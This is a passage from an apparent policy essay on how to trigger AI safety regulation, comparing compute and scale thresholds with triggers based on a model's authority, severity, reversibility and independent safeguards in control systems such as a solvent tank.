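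Each collision-avoidance network can give only five instructions, so engineers can work out what would happen if each one were wrong. A large language model that can write controller code, send messages and move valves has far more ways to cause harm. Designers can remove most of this difference by restricting what the plant accepts from the model. If it accepts only a target level between 1 and 3.5 metres, the hazard analysis needs to consider only bad targets, regardless of the model's size.

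Size also limits what engineers can prove, as the results for transformers showed. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted in 2020 that even the collision-avoidance networks still lacked a proof that no collision could happen. Their small size did not make them safe, but it made a closed-loop analysis practical, and that analysis found the danger. Nobody can yet run such an analysis on a model with billions of parameters.

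Heim and Koessler note that more capable models may fail less often, but that people rely on them for more important work. They say no data shows which effect is larger. For a plant owner, a larger model could therefore be safer or more dangerous than a smaller one.

Large models are also expensive to develop, which encourages many customers to share a few of them. Suppose 1,000 waterworks each have a different learned controller, and each controller has a 1% chance of a dangerous failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten sites fail each year, and almost never more than 30. Suppose instead that all 1,000 use one model, which has a 1% chance each year of meeting a condition that makes it fail everywhere. The long-run average is still ten failures a year, but in most years no sites fail, and about once a century all 1,000 fail together. Repair crews and bottled water might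 be enough for ten failures in a year, but not for 1,000 at once.

Goemans and colleagues call this dependence on one or a few models monoculture. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, adds that updates to a shared robot model could spread across industries faster than regulators can respond. Liu focuses mainly on jobs and market power, and acknowledges that data on such robots in use are scarce. Size is only an indirect measure of the problem, since a small network sold by a dominant pump manufacturer could have the same effect. Counting connected sites would measure it better. Heim and Koessler similarly suggest combining compute with the number of users for general-purpose models.

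A large model can also endanger a plant that never installed it, by helping an attacker break into the plant's control system. Triggers based on a model's scale or capability suit this risk much better than triggers based on its use, because the plant's owner has made no connection between the model and the plant for a regulator to find.

### Triggers based on the connection

Legislators could instead base a law on the features engineers already examine. The table shows five of them for the solvent tank when the learned controller moves the valve and the level rises at 5 millimetres a second.

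| Trigger | Question for the owner | Answer for the tank | Where the boundary blurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the output change the process without anything else agreeing? | Yes | An operator who approves every command out of habit |
| Severity | What is the worst realistic injury? | A death | How unlikely an outcome the owner may ignore |
| Reversibility | Can someone undo the action before it does harm? | The valve can close again, but nobody can undo a spill | Steps that are harmless alone but not together |
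| Time to intervene | How long is there between the first sign and the harm? | 40 seconds from 3.8 metres | When a person would really notice |
| Independence of protection | Does something else prevent harm if the component and its sensors fail? | Yes, the separate shutoff | Two safeguards that share a gauge |

Using authority and severity together would classify all four systems correctly, so the law would cover the drone, the car and the waterworks but not the letters. However, it would miss a language model whose advice leads an operator to ignore a real alarm, because the model has no formal authority. A law could cover this case by treating advice as a command when the operator has no separate way to check it.

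Whether the protection is independent is the best indicator of the danger. With a good separate shutoff, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years, and without one it overflows once every two years. But an owner often needs a full hazard analysis to find out whether protection is really independent, so a law cannot easily use independence to decide who must do one.

Heim and Koessler's principle suggests using authority and severity as a first filter, since an owner can usually judge both with little effort from the control diagram and a basic knowledge of the process. If the filter flagged a system, the owner would have to register it and analyse its hazards. The results, including the time available and the independence of the protection, would then determine whether an outside assessor has to approve the system.

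This approach has less clear boundaries than a compute threshold, and owners and regulators would argue about them. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, makes the general point that compute thresholds aim to regulate dangerous objects, and that rules based on how people use those objects are harder to write. But compute thresholds are also becoming a less clear guide to capability. Ord estimates that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much computing power when answering.

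The new filter would also cover a very large number of systems, some of them trivial. It would include a learned thermostat, for example, because the thermostat controls a boiler and a faulty boiler can kill. The definition in California's SB 1011 had this problem, since it covered earthquake shutoff valves. Regulators would have trouble finding the systems, because outsiders rarely see a plant connect a model to a valve, whereas a cloud provider can report a huge training run. Liu finds that no widely adopted public system tracks where robots with AI are in use, and proposes standard reports on them. Goemans and colleagues concede that picking out the relevant companies from so many would be difficult.

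Regulators could still use compute as one fact among several. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a law journal article, expects courts and agencies to weigh compute alongside a system's field of use, its safeguards and whether the setting is high-risk. The article also suggests that training compute could indicate that a regulated product has changed. That might work for a large model, but a quarter of a second of retraining could change everything the drone's network does.

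A new trigger would also have to fit with existing law. A driverless car already needs approval under vehicle rules in many countries, and a second test could leave two authorities assessing the same brakes. The EU took machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements to avoid that kind of overlap. But relying only on each sector's own rules can leave a system such as the solvent tank uncovered. The best compromise is probably a general rule that applies only where no sector law already requires an equivalent hazard analysis. Companies would then have a reason to claim that their existing paperwork is equivalent, so the law would have to state what the analysis must contain.
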